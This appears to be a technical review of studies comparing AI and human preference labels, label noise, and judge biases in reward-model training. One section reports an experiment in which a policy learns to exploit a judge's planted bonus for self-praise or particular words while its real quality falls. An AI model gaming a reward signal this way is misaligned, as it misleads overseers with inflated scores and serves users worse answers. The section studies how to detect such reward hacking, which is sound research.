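In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used OPT-125M as the labeler. It has 125 million parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the language models usually chosen for the job. They split about 100,000 of Anthropic's human-labeled comparisons in half, trained the small model on the human labels in one half, and had it label the other half. They then trained larger models on the small model's labels, and matching copies on the human labels for the same pairs.

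Tao and Li trained with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They scored the results with a "gold" reward model, a strong existing model that stands in for human evaluators.

| Policy | Labels from the small model | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 6.65 | 6.19 |
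| OPT, 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7.90 | 7.19 |

The small model's labels also gave better results than human labels with policies from the Llama and Gemma families, and with all four OPT policies on Reddit summaries. The gaps are modest. When Tao and Li repeated the 1.3-billion-parameter comparison with five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67. The variances they report, 0.12 and 0.14, imply that a single run typically differs from the average by about 0.35 points, which is more than the gap. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 100 prompts and rated them about equal. It is therefore safer to say that the small model's labels matched human labels than that they beat them.

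Even matching the results of training on human labels was surprising, because the small model agreed with those labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li randomly reversed 39.4% of the human labels to test whether any labels with that level of agreement would have done as well.

| Labels for the 1.3-billion policy | Match with human labels | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 4.63 |
| Small model | 60.6% | 4.84 |
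| Human, with random reversals | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Small model, only pairs where it matched people | 100% | 4.78 |
| Small model, only pairs where it contradicted people | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human, only the reversed pairs | 0% | 1.53 |

The policy scored 2.22 before any of this training. The second and third rows differ by 0.93 points, well beyond the variation among runs, so two sets of labels with identical agreement produced clearly different policies. This is some of the best evidence that the agreement percentage alone doesn't determine whether labels are good enough.

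The difference arises because the small model mostly mislabeled pairs of answers that were similar in quality, whereas random reversals affected obvious pairs as often as close ones. The gold model scored the human-preferred answer 2.27 points higher on average where the small model agreed with people, but only 0.36 points higher where it disagreed.

Some of the small model's disagreements with human annotators were probably not mistakes. For a question about which vegetables offer the most health benefits, one answer suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, and the other replied, "Most health benefits, or more specifically, most nutrients?" The small model preferred the first answer and the human annotator the second. The gold model agreed with the small model in 44.3% of all such disagreements. When GPT-4 was asked about the same pair ten times, its choice also varied more often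 on these pairs than on pairs where the small model and people agreed.

In the table, even labels that contradicted people every time improved the policy. Before direct preference optimization, each policy learned to imitate the answers its labels preferred. In the pairs where the small model contradicted people, its choices scored 5.17 on average, against 4.23 for the answers that people rejected across the whole dataset. The policy was therefore imitating reasonable answers, even though people preferred the other answer in each pair.

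Tao and Li's experiment may offer only limited support for training on AI labels. It is closer to a test of whether a model can learn the general trend in human labels and discard some of the noise. The small model had learned from roughly 50,000 human labels, unlike a general-purpose language model that is simply prompted for labels, and Tao and Li got almost the same score, 4.86, when they replaced it with an ordinary reward model. When the small model had an eighth as many human labels to learn from, the policy trained on its labels scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 for the policy trained on human labels.

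When GPT-4, a general-purpose model, labeled the same data from a prompt, the resulting policy scored 4.52, slightly below the 4.63 for human labels. Tao and Li conclude that a small specialised labeler can be better than a large one working from a prompt. The gap between the small labeler's 4.84 and GPT-4's 4.52 is about the size of the variation between runs, so it would take more runs to confirm their conclusion. The study also had no human evaluators, and the gold model may share some of the labelers' preferences.

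### What happens when the human labels are cleaned first

In *RLTHF*, a dialogue policy trained on human labels appeared clearly better than one trained on GPT-4o's labels. However, the researchers had altered the human labels. They first trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the labels for dialogue and 20% for summaries. They treated the altered labels as correct throughout the study.

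They also trained policies on the original labels, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows how often each set of labels matched the cleaned labels and the win rate of the resulting policy.

| Labels | Dialogue: match | Dialogue: win rate | Summaries: match | Summaries: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 49.2% | 78.8% | 59.2% |
| Original human | 75% | 51.0% | 80% | 59.4% |
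| GPT-4o, with selected human corrections | 89.6% | 58.1% | 88.0% | 62.3% |
| Cleaned human | 100% | 55.7% | 100% | 60.2% |

The human advantage on dialogue falls from 6.5 points to 1.8, a difference that could be chance with about 4,000 test prompts. GPT-4o and the original annotators matched the cleaned labels about equally often, and their labels trained about equally good policies. This suggests that label quality matters more than whether a person or a model supplied the labels. But if quality means agreement with the cleaned labels, the cleaned labels themselves should have come first, and they came second. The evaluator was also a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to favor concise answers.

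Cleaning the human labels with a reward model improved the policy on both tasks. Tao and Li found a similar result when they replaced human labels with a small model's predictions. Both studies used Anthropic's conversations and found that the human labels in them could be improved. That may help explain why AI labels did better than human labels on harmlessness in the Google study, which used the same source.

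Human corrections helped most when the researchers targeted them. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then replaced those labels with human ones on pairs where the model's predictions contradicted the label or were uncertain. Only 6% to 7% of the data needed human labels. These targeted corrections raised the dialogue win rate to 58.1%, compared with 52.5% for the same number placed at random. Lee and colleagues had earlier combined a full set of human labels with a full set of AI labels. Their policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, no better than the 74% for human labels alone.

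### Where careful human labels win

Among the newer comparisons, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows the clearest advantage for human labels. The researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and added preference pairs from public datasets. The score rose by 0.1 points when AI labelers decided which of the new pairs to trust, and by 2.3 points when people decided. AI labelers that were shown similar pairs already judged by people raised the score by 0.9 points more than AI labelers without those examples.

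A second experiment shows what made the human labels valuable. People who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6 points that reward models could vary between batches of training data. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they had search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure as well. Quick human judgments were hardly better than AI ones in these tests, and the large gains came from people who checked facts and ran code, often with an AI's help.

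*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, makes a stronger case for human labels. The researchers collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators, who were not allowed to use language models. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience to judge code. At least three people judged each pair, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely. Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two difficult tests of whether a model can pick the better answer. Earlier reward models had scored about ten points lower.

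Wang and colleagues argue that the AI labeler's accuracy limits datasets such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. But the gains from cleaning human labels suggest that a reward model can sometimes be more accurate than its labels, so this limit may not be strict. Wang and colleagues also didn't train the same reward model on AI labels for the same pairs, so their scores can't show whether the limit holds. Two months later, a *Skywork-Reward-V2* model scored 92.8% and 80.0% on the same two tests with about a ninth as many parameters. It was trained on 26 million pairs, most of them selected or relabeled by models that learned from a much smaller set of human judgments.

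All these scores measure accuracy, and choosing by accuracy would have selected the wrong reward model in Google's experiment. Neither study used the scores to compare policies trained on human and AI labels. The benchmarks also don't always agree. The Skywork researchers found that models that improved from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench, an older test, often did no better on newer ones.

The case for human labels is strongest in specialist work. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well language models judge answers compared with human specialists, and they point out that leading AI companies were still hiring specialists to label data. Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI and human labels on Reddit summaries and everyday conversation, which most people can judge without training. They advise against extending their result to medicine, law or employment, where they think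 labels from trained human experts should remain the standard.

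## Labels that are wrong at random

Real AI labels contain many kinds of mistakes, which makes it hard to tell what effect each kind has. Researchers can study one kind at a time by deliberately corrupting good labels. The simplest way is to reverse some labels at random. A reward model is most likely to average out mistakes of this kind, and a short calculation shows when it can and how many extra labels it needs.

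### How the right order survives

Let $p$ be the share of labels that would favor answer A over answer B if there were no mistakes, and let $e$ be the probability that a mistake reverses a label. A label can favor A because the labeler chose A and no mistake occurred, or because the labeler chose B and a mistake reversed the choice. The share of labels that favor A is then

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

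Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

When $e$ is below one half, mistakes shrink A's lead but cannot reverse it. At one half the labels contain no information, and above one half they favor the wrong answer.

Suppose 80% of labels would favor A if all were correct, but a random 20% are reversed. A's share falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference share of $p$ corresponds to a score gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher.

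A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Suppose $n$ labels bear on the same question. They usually come from many pairs that share a feature, since most pairs have only one label. When preferences are close to even, the share favoring A varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Mistakes multiply the lead by $1-2e$, so the standard deviation has to shrink by the same factor to keep the lead equally visible. This requires

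$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many when $e$ is 0.2. The cost is higher for a lopsided preference, because mistakes also make its labels more variable. For the pair that splits 80 to 20, the multiple is 3.8.

| Labels reversed | Labels favoring A | Score gap | Labels needed, close pair | Labels needed, this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
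| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 times | 3.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 times | 38.5 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Under the close-pair formula, 92,000 labels with 22% reversed at random are equivalent to about 29,000 clean ones. With 37.3% reversed, which is the disagreement rate of Google's smallest PaLM 2 labeler, they are equivalent to about 6,000. That is still a usable dataset, although the PaLM 2 labeler's mistakes were not random.

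Random mistakes shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. When they reverse 20% of labels, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons on average, so no gap can exceed 1.39 points. A gap of 4.60, which corresponds to a preference of 99 to 1, shrinks to 1.35, while a gap of 0.41 shrinks to 0.24. The reward model can still rank the answers correctly, but it understates how bad the worst ones are.

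The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns general features. But a large model can memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones, in which case the mistakes do not cancel. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting this overfitting with a reward model that represents the uncertainty in each score.

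### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested how many random labels a reward model can tolerate. They used HelpSteer2, where people grade each comparison between two answers on a seven-step scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with 0 for answers that are about equal. Their reward model learns to score answers and also learns the score gaps that separate one grade from the next, such as "slightly better" from "better". They replaced a share of the training grades with grades drawn at random from the seven.

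Replacing a grade with a random one does less damage than reversing it. If an answer won under the original grade, it also wins under three of the seven possible replacements, loses under three and ties under one. Replacing half of the grades therefore reverses only about 21% of them. The table's second column shows how many of the labels that still have a winner have the original one.

| Grades replaced at random | Winner unchanged | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
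|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 89% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 77% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 64% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% corruption matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3.9 points. The fall could be due to chance. In a related test, accuracy on RewardBench was 80.8% when the researchers moved three quarters of the grades one step up or down, and 84.6% when they moved all of them. More corruption should not improve accuracy, so differences of about four points probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

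The losses at 50% and 75% are more convincing because they appear on both tests. Even so, they support the idea that reward models average out mistakes. With three quarters of the grades replaced, only 64% of the labels with a winner had the original winner, yet the reward model ranked 72.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly. This comparison is imperfect because the test pairs may be easier than the training pairs. Accuracy on the harder RM-Bench was only 59.7%.

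Accuracy fell first on difficult distinctions, as the calculation predicts for pairs with a small lead. RewardBench has one category of ordinary conversation pairs and another of deliberately tricky ones. At 75% corruption, accuracy had fallen from 94.1% to 87.2% on the ordinary pairs and from 72.8% to 54.8%, close to guessing, on the tricky ones.

Moving grades by one step did little harm on either benchmark. A one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. Many labels can apparently be wrong about the strength of a preference without doing much harm to a reward model, as long as the direction is right. The researchers tested this only with their own training method, so the results don't show whether the same is true of a standard reward model.

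An older study, Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), seems much more pessimistic. It found that raising the noise rate by ten percentage points could lower a policy's win rate by 30 points. The researchers sampled pairs of answers from a model with 770 million parameters, had a larger "gold" reward model label them, and reversed a chosen share of the labels. They then trained the small model on the pairs with direct preference optimization and used the gold model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

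The 30-point loss occurred only when the labels were already very noisy. Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy beat its starting model more than half the time at 45% noise, but not at 50%.

The formula predicts this shape. A fixed number of labels with error rate $e$ is equivalent to $(1-2e)^2$ times as many clean labels. That is 64% at 10% noise, 36% at 20%, 4% at 40% and 0% at 50%. In the 2026 study, most of the reward models' accuracy loss also came as noise approached 50%. On RewardBench, accuracy fell 12 points as the share of wrong winners rose from 0% to 36%, and another 19 points as it rose from 36% to 50%.

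The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. Replacing half the grades corresponds to roughly 23% reversals, which is milder than 40% noise, and Gao and colleagues also found moderate losses at about that level. The newer study tested how well a reward model ranks fixed pairs, while Gao and colleagues tested a policy. Their uncorrupted labels were also perfect by construction, because the same model supplied them and judged the result. HelpSteer2's human grades already contain some mistakes, so adding noise changes less.

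Gao and colleagues also simulated mistakes that were more likely when two answers were closer in quality. These did about as much harm as random reversals at the same rate, but in Tao and Li's experiment such mistakes did less harm than random ones. The results may conflict partly because the studies measured success differently. Gao and colleagues used win rates, which count narrow and decisive wins equally, while Tao and Li compared average scores, which mistakes on close pairs should affect less.

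### Mistakes that cluster on hard pairs

Real labelers make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM, and one reply moves it to 2 PM. Almost everyone will choose the other reply. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. Even if most people would prefer the practical reply, many labels will favor the sympathetic one.

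Mistakes can be more common on some kinds of pair without ruining the reward model. The formula for $p'$ applies separately to each kind, so the right order survives wherever mistakes reverse fewer than half of the labels. But the average mistake rate no longer determines how many labels are enough. Imagine two labelers that are each wrong on a quarter of all pairs:

| | Easy half: mistakes | Easy half: labels needed | Hard half: mistakes | Hard half: labels needed |
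|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread mistakes | 25% | 4 times | 25% | 4 times |
| Clustered mistakes | 5% | 1.2 times | 45% | 100 times |

If mistakes cluster on the hard pairs, an amount of data that would be enough for evenly spread mistakes would teach a reward model the easy pairs very well but the hard ones hardly at all. If the mistake rate on hard pairs rose to 55%, the labels would favor the wrong answers, and more labels would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong order.

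Mistakes are easier to find when they cluster. Gao and colleagues tried removing pairs that the gold model scored as close. When labels were reversed at random, this did not help, because the remaining pairs contained the same share of wrong labels. When mistakes were concentrated on close pairs, it raised the win rate, even after the researchers had removed more than half of the data. Removing almost everything made the policy worse again. These results are the best such a filter could achieve, because it relied on the gold model, and a developer with access to that model would not need noisy labels.

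Without a gold model, it is hard to measure how many labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with *CleanRM*, estimates this with Cleanlab, a tool for finding likely label errors. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of labels in the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback. It flagged 39% in Anthropic's conversations and 48% in SHP, another set of human preferences.

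These percentages are unreliable as error rates. A mistake that GPT-4 made consistently in its UltraFeedback ratings would probably go unnoticed, because it would fit the rest of the data. The figure for Anthropic's conversations may be too high. The researchers counted 321,600 labels, about twice the number of comparisons in that dataset, so they probably split each pair into one "good" and one "bad" answer. A decent answer that lost to a better one would then be labeled "bad" and look like an error.

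### Correcting for the mistakes

The same paper proposes SelectiveRM, which ignores labels that contradict those of similar examples. It works on answers rated individually, not on pairs. A language model represents each question and answer as a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The reward model then predicts a rating for every answer, and the method matches the labels in a batch to these predictions. Each match has a penalty, which is higher when the two texts differ more or when the label is further from the predicted rating.

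SelectiveRM uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching one set of items to another with the smallest total mismatch. The standard version has to match every label, but SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share and leaves out the labels that fit worst, which tend to be those that disagree with their neighbours. The reward model trains on the rest, and the process repeats. The best share to keep was roughly the share of labels that were correct, so a developer needs some estimate of how many labels are wrong.

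The method depends on wrong labels looking inconsistent. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail when mistakes follow a pattern, because the wrong labels would then be consistent with each other.

CleanRM addresses the problem by adding a few labels that are known to be right. It also works on single answers, which it treats as simply good or bad:

1. The developer sets aside a small set of clean labels.
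2. For every other answer, a small network estimates the probability $\mu$ that a good answer received a bad label, and the probability $\nu$ that a bad answer received a good one.
3. The method uses these estimates to repair each label $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

4. The network adjusts its estimates until the repaired labels match the clean labels of similar answers as closely as possible, again using optimal transport.
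5. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with a loss that corrects for the estimated mistakes.

The repair formula is the earlier equation for $p'$ solved for $p$, with separate rates for the two kinds of mistake. If both rates are 20%, a good label becomes 1.33 and a bad one becomes −0.33. These numbers make no sense as individual ratings, but averaging them over all the labels recovers the true value. In the earlier example, 68% of the labels were favorable, so the average is 0.68 × 1.33 − 0.32 × 0.33, or 0.8.

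The corrected loss works similarly. When both rates are 20%, the corrected loss for a good label is 1.33 times the ordinary loss for a good label minus 0.33 times the loss for a bad one. Pan and colleagues prove that this equals the loss on clean labels on average if the estimated rates are right. However, the correction cannot restore lost information. At 40% noise, the two weights become 3 and −2, so each label changes the reward model more, often in the wrong direction. The developer still needs many more labels than with clean data.

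To test the method, the researchers took three public datasets, treated their existing labels as correct, and added noise whose rate varied from answer to answer. They kept 5% of the training labels clean. The table shows $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse predictions.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
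|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Correction with one noise rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate noise rate for each answer produced most of CleanRM's improvement. This is strong evidence that a single noise rate describes this data poorly, although the researchers had designed the noise to vary.

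On UltraFeedback, the benefit of CleanRM's clean labels levelled off at about 60% of them, or 3% of the training data. More clean labels made almost no difference when the noise rate was 5%, but helped noticeably at 15%.

The improvement carried over to policies trained with the reward models. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size, each once with the corrected reward model and once with the uncorrected one, then tested them on requests designed to elicit harmful answers. On HarmBench, one of the tests, correction raised the share of safe answers from 66.5% to 79.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 69.6% for the Llama model, as judged by another language model.

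These results probably show the method at its best. The simulated mistakes were based on the predictions of a model trained on the clean data, so they may be easier for another model to estimate than real labelers' mistakes. In UltraFeedback, the "clean" labels are GPT-4's own ratings, so recovering them doesn't measure agreement with people. Correcting AI labels toward human preferences would require human labels for the clean set. The method would also need adapting, because Pan and colleagues have not yet extended it to pairs.

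### When a wrong label is the reward

More evidence about noise comes from training without a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the policy's answer, for example by comparing it with a stored solution to a maths problem. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the stored solution is wrong, the policy gets 0 for the right answer and may get 1 for a wrong one.

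This is only indirect evidence about preference labels. A reward model combines labels from many pairs before it scores the policy's outputs, whereas a wrong solution affects every attempt at its problem in the same way. Mistakes in the solutions can cancel only if the policy learns something useful across many problems.

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how much this kind of noise matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that in most settings, policies trained with up to 30% wrong solutions performed about as well as those trained with none. Qwen models kept improving in maths and science with up to 70% wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found no safe level of noise. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the solutions were wrong, and by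 9.8% when all of them were.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for maths; five larger models for database queries |
| Tasks | Maths, science and graph puzzles | Maths and database queries |
| Training problems | Usually 2,048, chosen to be neither trivial nor impossible for the model | 12,769 maths problems with wrong solutions; 600 database queries |
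| Source of wrong solutions | The model's own most common wrong answer | The model's own wrong answers, checked again; real annotation errors |

The choice of model does not explain why the two studies disagree. Zhu and Kang found that noise hurt the performance of a Qwen model trained on extra maths, the kind of model that tolerated noise best in the other study. The source of the wrong solutions does not explain it either, since both studies took them from the model's own mistakes.

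The studies' different definitions of success explain more of the disagreement. Rahman and colleagues say that Qwen "maintained gains" at 70% noise, meaning it still improved on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the comparison with clean data. A policy can improve on its starting model and still do worse than it would have with clean data. In Zhu and Kang's own experiment, even a policy trained entirely on wrong solutions did better than its starting model when given one attempt at each problem, though it did worse when given several.

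Some of the improvement under noise may come from the policy learning to format its answers properly, which raises its score even if it learns no mathematics. When Zhu and Kang rewarded the policy only for putting its final answer in a box, it did at least as well as when they trained it on wrong solutions.

The actual noise may also have been lower than the stated percentages. An earlier study reported that training on entirely incorrect solutions worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked its data with a program that compares mathematical expressions, a language model judge, and GPT-5 Pro, and removed 16.4% of the "incorrect" solutions because they appeared to be right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and some answers were correct but written in an unexpected form. If the same share of the wrong solutions in the study by Rahman and colleagues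 were actually right, their 30% and 70% noise levels would really be about 25% and 59%.

A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, and the steps that lead to them may have little in common from one problem to the next, while correct reasoning is useful on many problems. This could explain why a policy with a good grounding in mathematics can still learn when most of the stored solutions are wrong. If each mistake instead reversed a preference between two answers, even a 59% error rate would make training fail, because more than half of the preferences would be reversed.

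Other results fit this explanation. Llama models on maths and science, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse once half the solutions were wrong. On maths, Llama earned nearly the same rewards during training at every noise level, which suggests it was memorising wrong solutions as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues then trained a small Llama model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked examples of reasoning. This model improved when trained at 70% noise, whereas the standard Llama model had not.

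The studies are therefore largely compatible. With a well-prepared model and a moderate number of wrong solutions, the policy still improves, but usually by less than it would with clean data. The studies differ most on whether the loss is negligible below 30% noise. A loss of one or two percent, like the one Zhu and Kang measured at 10% noise, could easily count as "close" to clean performance in the other study.

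Better training algorithms have not removed the loss. Zhu and Kang tried five, including one that was designed for noisy rewards and given the true noise rate. With half of the solutions wrong, all five still scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary training on clean data.

Correcting the data worked better. The researchers took 600 training examples from BIRD, a public dataset of questions about databases, and found real mistakes by human annotators in 372 of them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original data than when trained on the corrected data.

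## Labels that are wrong in a pattern

Suppose two AI labelers each compare 1,000 pairs of answers and agree with people on 80% of them. The first labeler's 200 mistakes fall at random. The second picks the worse answer to all 200 questions that ask for medical advice and is right on the other 800.

A developer trains a reward model on each labeler's verdicts, with enough further labels of the same quality for random mistakes to cancel. In the ideal case, the results are:

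| | Random mistakes | Mistakes on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement, medical pairs | 80% | 0% |
| Agreement, other pairs | 80% | 100% |
| Reward model's accuracy, medical pairs | near 100% | near 0% |
| Reward model's accuracy, other pairs | near 100% | near 100% |

The first labeler favors the better answer 80% of the time on every kind of question, so the better answer still ranks higher on all of them. The second labeler's medical labels all favor the worse answer. A reward model can easily recognise a medical question from its wording, so it learns to reverse its ranking on those questions. A policy trained with this reward model would improve on most questions while its medical advice got worse, and the developer could not detect this from the 80% agreement.

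Most patterns are less extreme. A labeler may simply give weight to something that people don't care about. *ABC-Align* simulates this with answers that have 20 numerical features. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, $w^* \cdot x$, while the biased labeler ranks answers by

$$(w^* + \mu v) \cdot x$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction and $\mu$ is the strength of the bias. Suppose the bias is as strong as the true weights and unrelated to them. The labeler's weights then point 45 degrees away from the true ones, and it misranks 45/180 of pairs, or 25%. A reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would learn the biased weights and misrank the same 25%, however many labels it had. If random reversals had caused the 25%, it could recover the true weights.

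Errors in human labels can also follow a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose condition sways their judgment on certain prompts, possibly in the same direction for many raters at once. If this lowers the share of raters who prefer answer A from 60% to 40%, a reward model that fits the labels exactly will go from scoring A 0.41 higher than the other answer to scoring it 0.41 lower. Based on earlier work on label noise, the paper argues that reward models are likely to learn such shifts and that more data does not reliably prevent this.

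### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the score that an AI judge gives an answer into three parts:

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The noise tends to cancel over many answers, but the bias does not. If a judge adds 0.5 points for self-praise, a self-praising answer with a real quality of 0.6 scores 1.1 and beats a plain answer with a real quality of 0.9.

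Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. With an ordinary judge, nobody can observe $B$ and $r_{\text{true}}$ separately, so they built a judge with a known bias. One language model graded each answer against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 points if the answer had a chosen feature (particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format). They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on either detailed instructions or health questions, using the total score as the reward with no reward model.

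In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between training steps 68 and 478. The total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The policy did not exploit blessings in the instruction task or the special format in the health task. The researchers suspect that its answers rarely had these features in those tasks, so training had little to reinforce.

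They then tested the policies on a separate benchmark for each task.

| Bonus during training | Instructions (IFBench) | Health (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| None | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Particular format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Blessing phrases | not exploited | 43.2 |

All three policies that exploited a bonus in the instruction task ended up worse than the starting model. In the health task, two of the three scored slightly above the starting model but lost most of the improvement that training without a bonus produced.

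Evaluation by another language model can fail to detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the policy that had learned self-praise in the instruction task scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator favored the same habits that the biased judge had rewarded.

The experiment shows what a patterned error can do, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in practice. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, and the score they treated as clean came from a language model with its own biases.

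### Biases that many labelers share

Language models have several well-known biases when they compare answers. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 12 of them in 11 language models and 7 reward models. They started with pairs of answers that people had judged. To test biases of style, they had a language model rewrite each pair so that the worse answer had the feature being tested and the better one lacked it. Another model then removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better.

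The researchers counted how often a verdict that had been right became wrong. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the models.

| Worse answer's advantage | Language models | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 11.2% to 73.8% | 12.5% to 38.2% |
| More attractive formatting | 12.2% to 61.9% | 20.4% to 50.2% |
| More confident tone | 5.9% to 68.4% | 6.3% to 28.1% |
| Shown first | 7.9% to 52.8% | does not apply |

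Models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were among the least affected. The study's language models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Two of the reward models closely resemble the pair of labelers in the medical example. Both have 8 billion parameters, and they ranked 83.0% and 83.1% of the original pairs correctly. After the rewriting, the first model got 11.4% of its correctly ranked pairs wrong, and the second got 23.3% wrong. The 11.4% probably overstates the first model's bias, because the rewriting changed 288 of its rankings from right to wrong but also changed 243 from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. For GPT-3.5, 1,087 rankings went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by about 21 points.

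A reward model can score longer answers higher even when the labels contain no such pattern. *Aligning to Illusions* swapped half of the labels at random, which left them with no information about quality. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.39 with these labels, up from 0.16 with clean ones.

Position bias can be stronger than length bias, but it does less harm to a reward model, which isn't given the order in which the judge read the answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict only half the time, so the order must have decided many comparisons. Averaging the two verdicts removes this bias but discards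 any real preference the judge had on pairs where its verdict changed.

The same study found that judges from all four model families favored their own family's answers. Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges from that family gave them more support than outside judges did, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mix bias with answer quality. That comparison makes Qwen appear biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, but the Qwen models also wrote the best answers and the Yi models the worst.

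Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, the judges found each word or word piece about twice as predictable in their own family's answers as in other answers. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability caused the effect.

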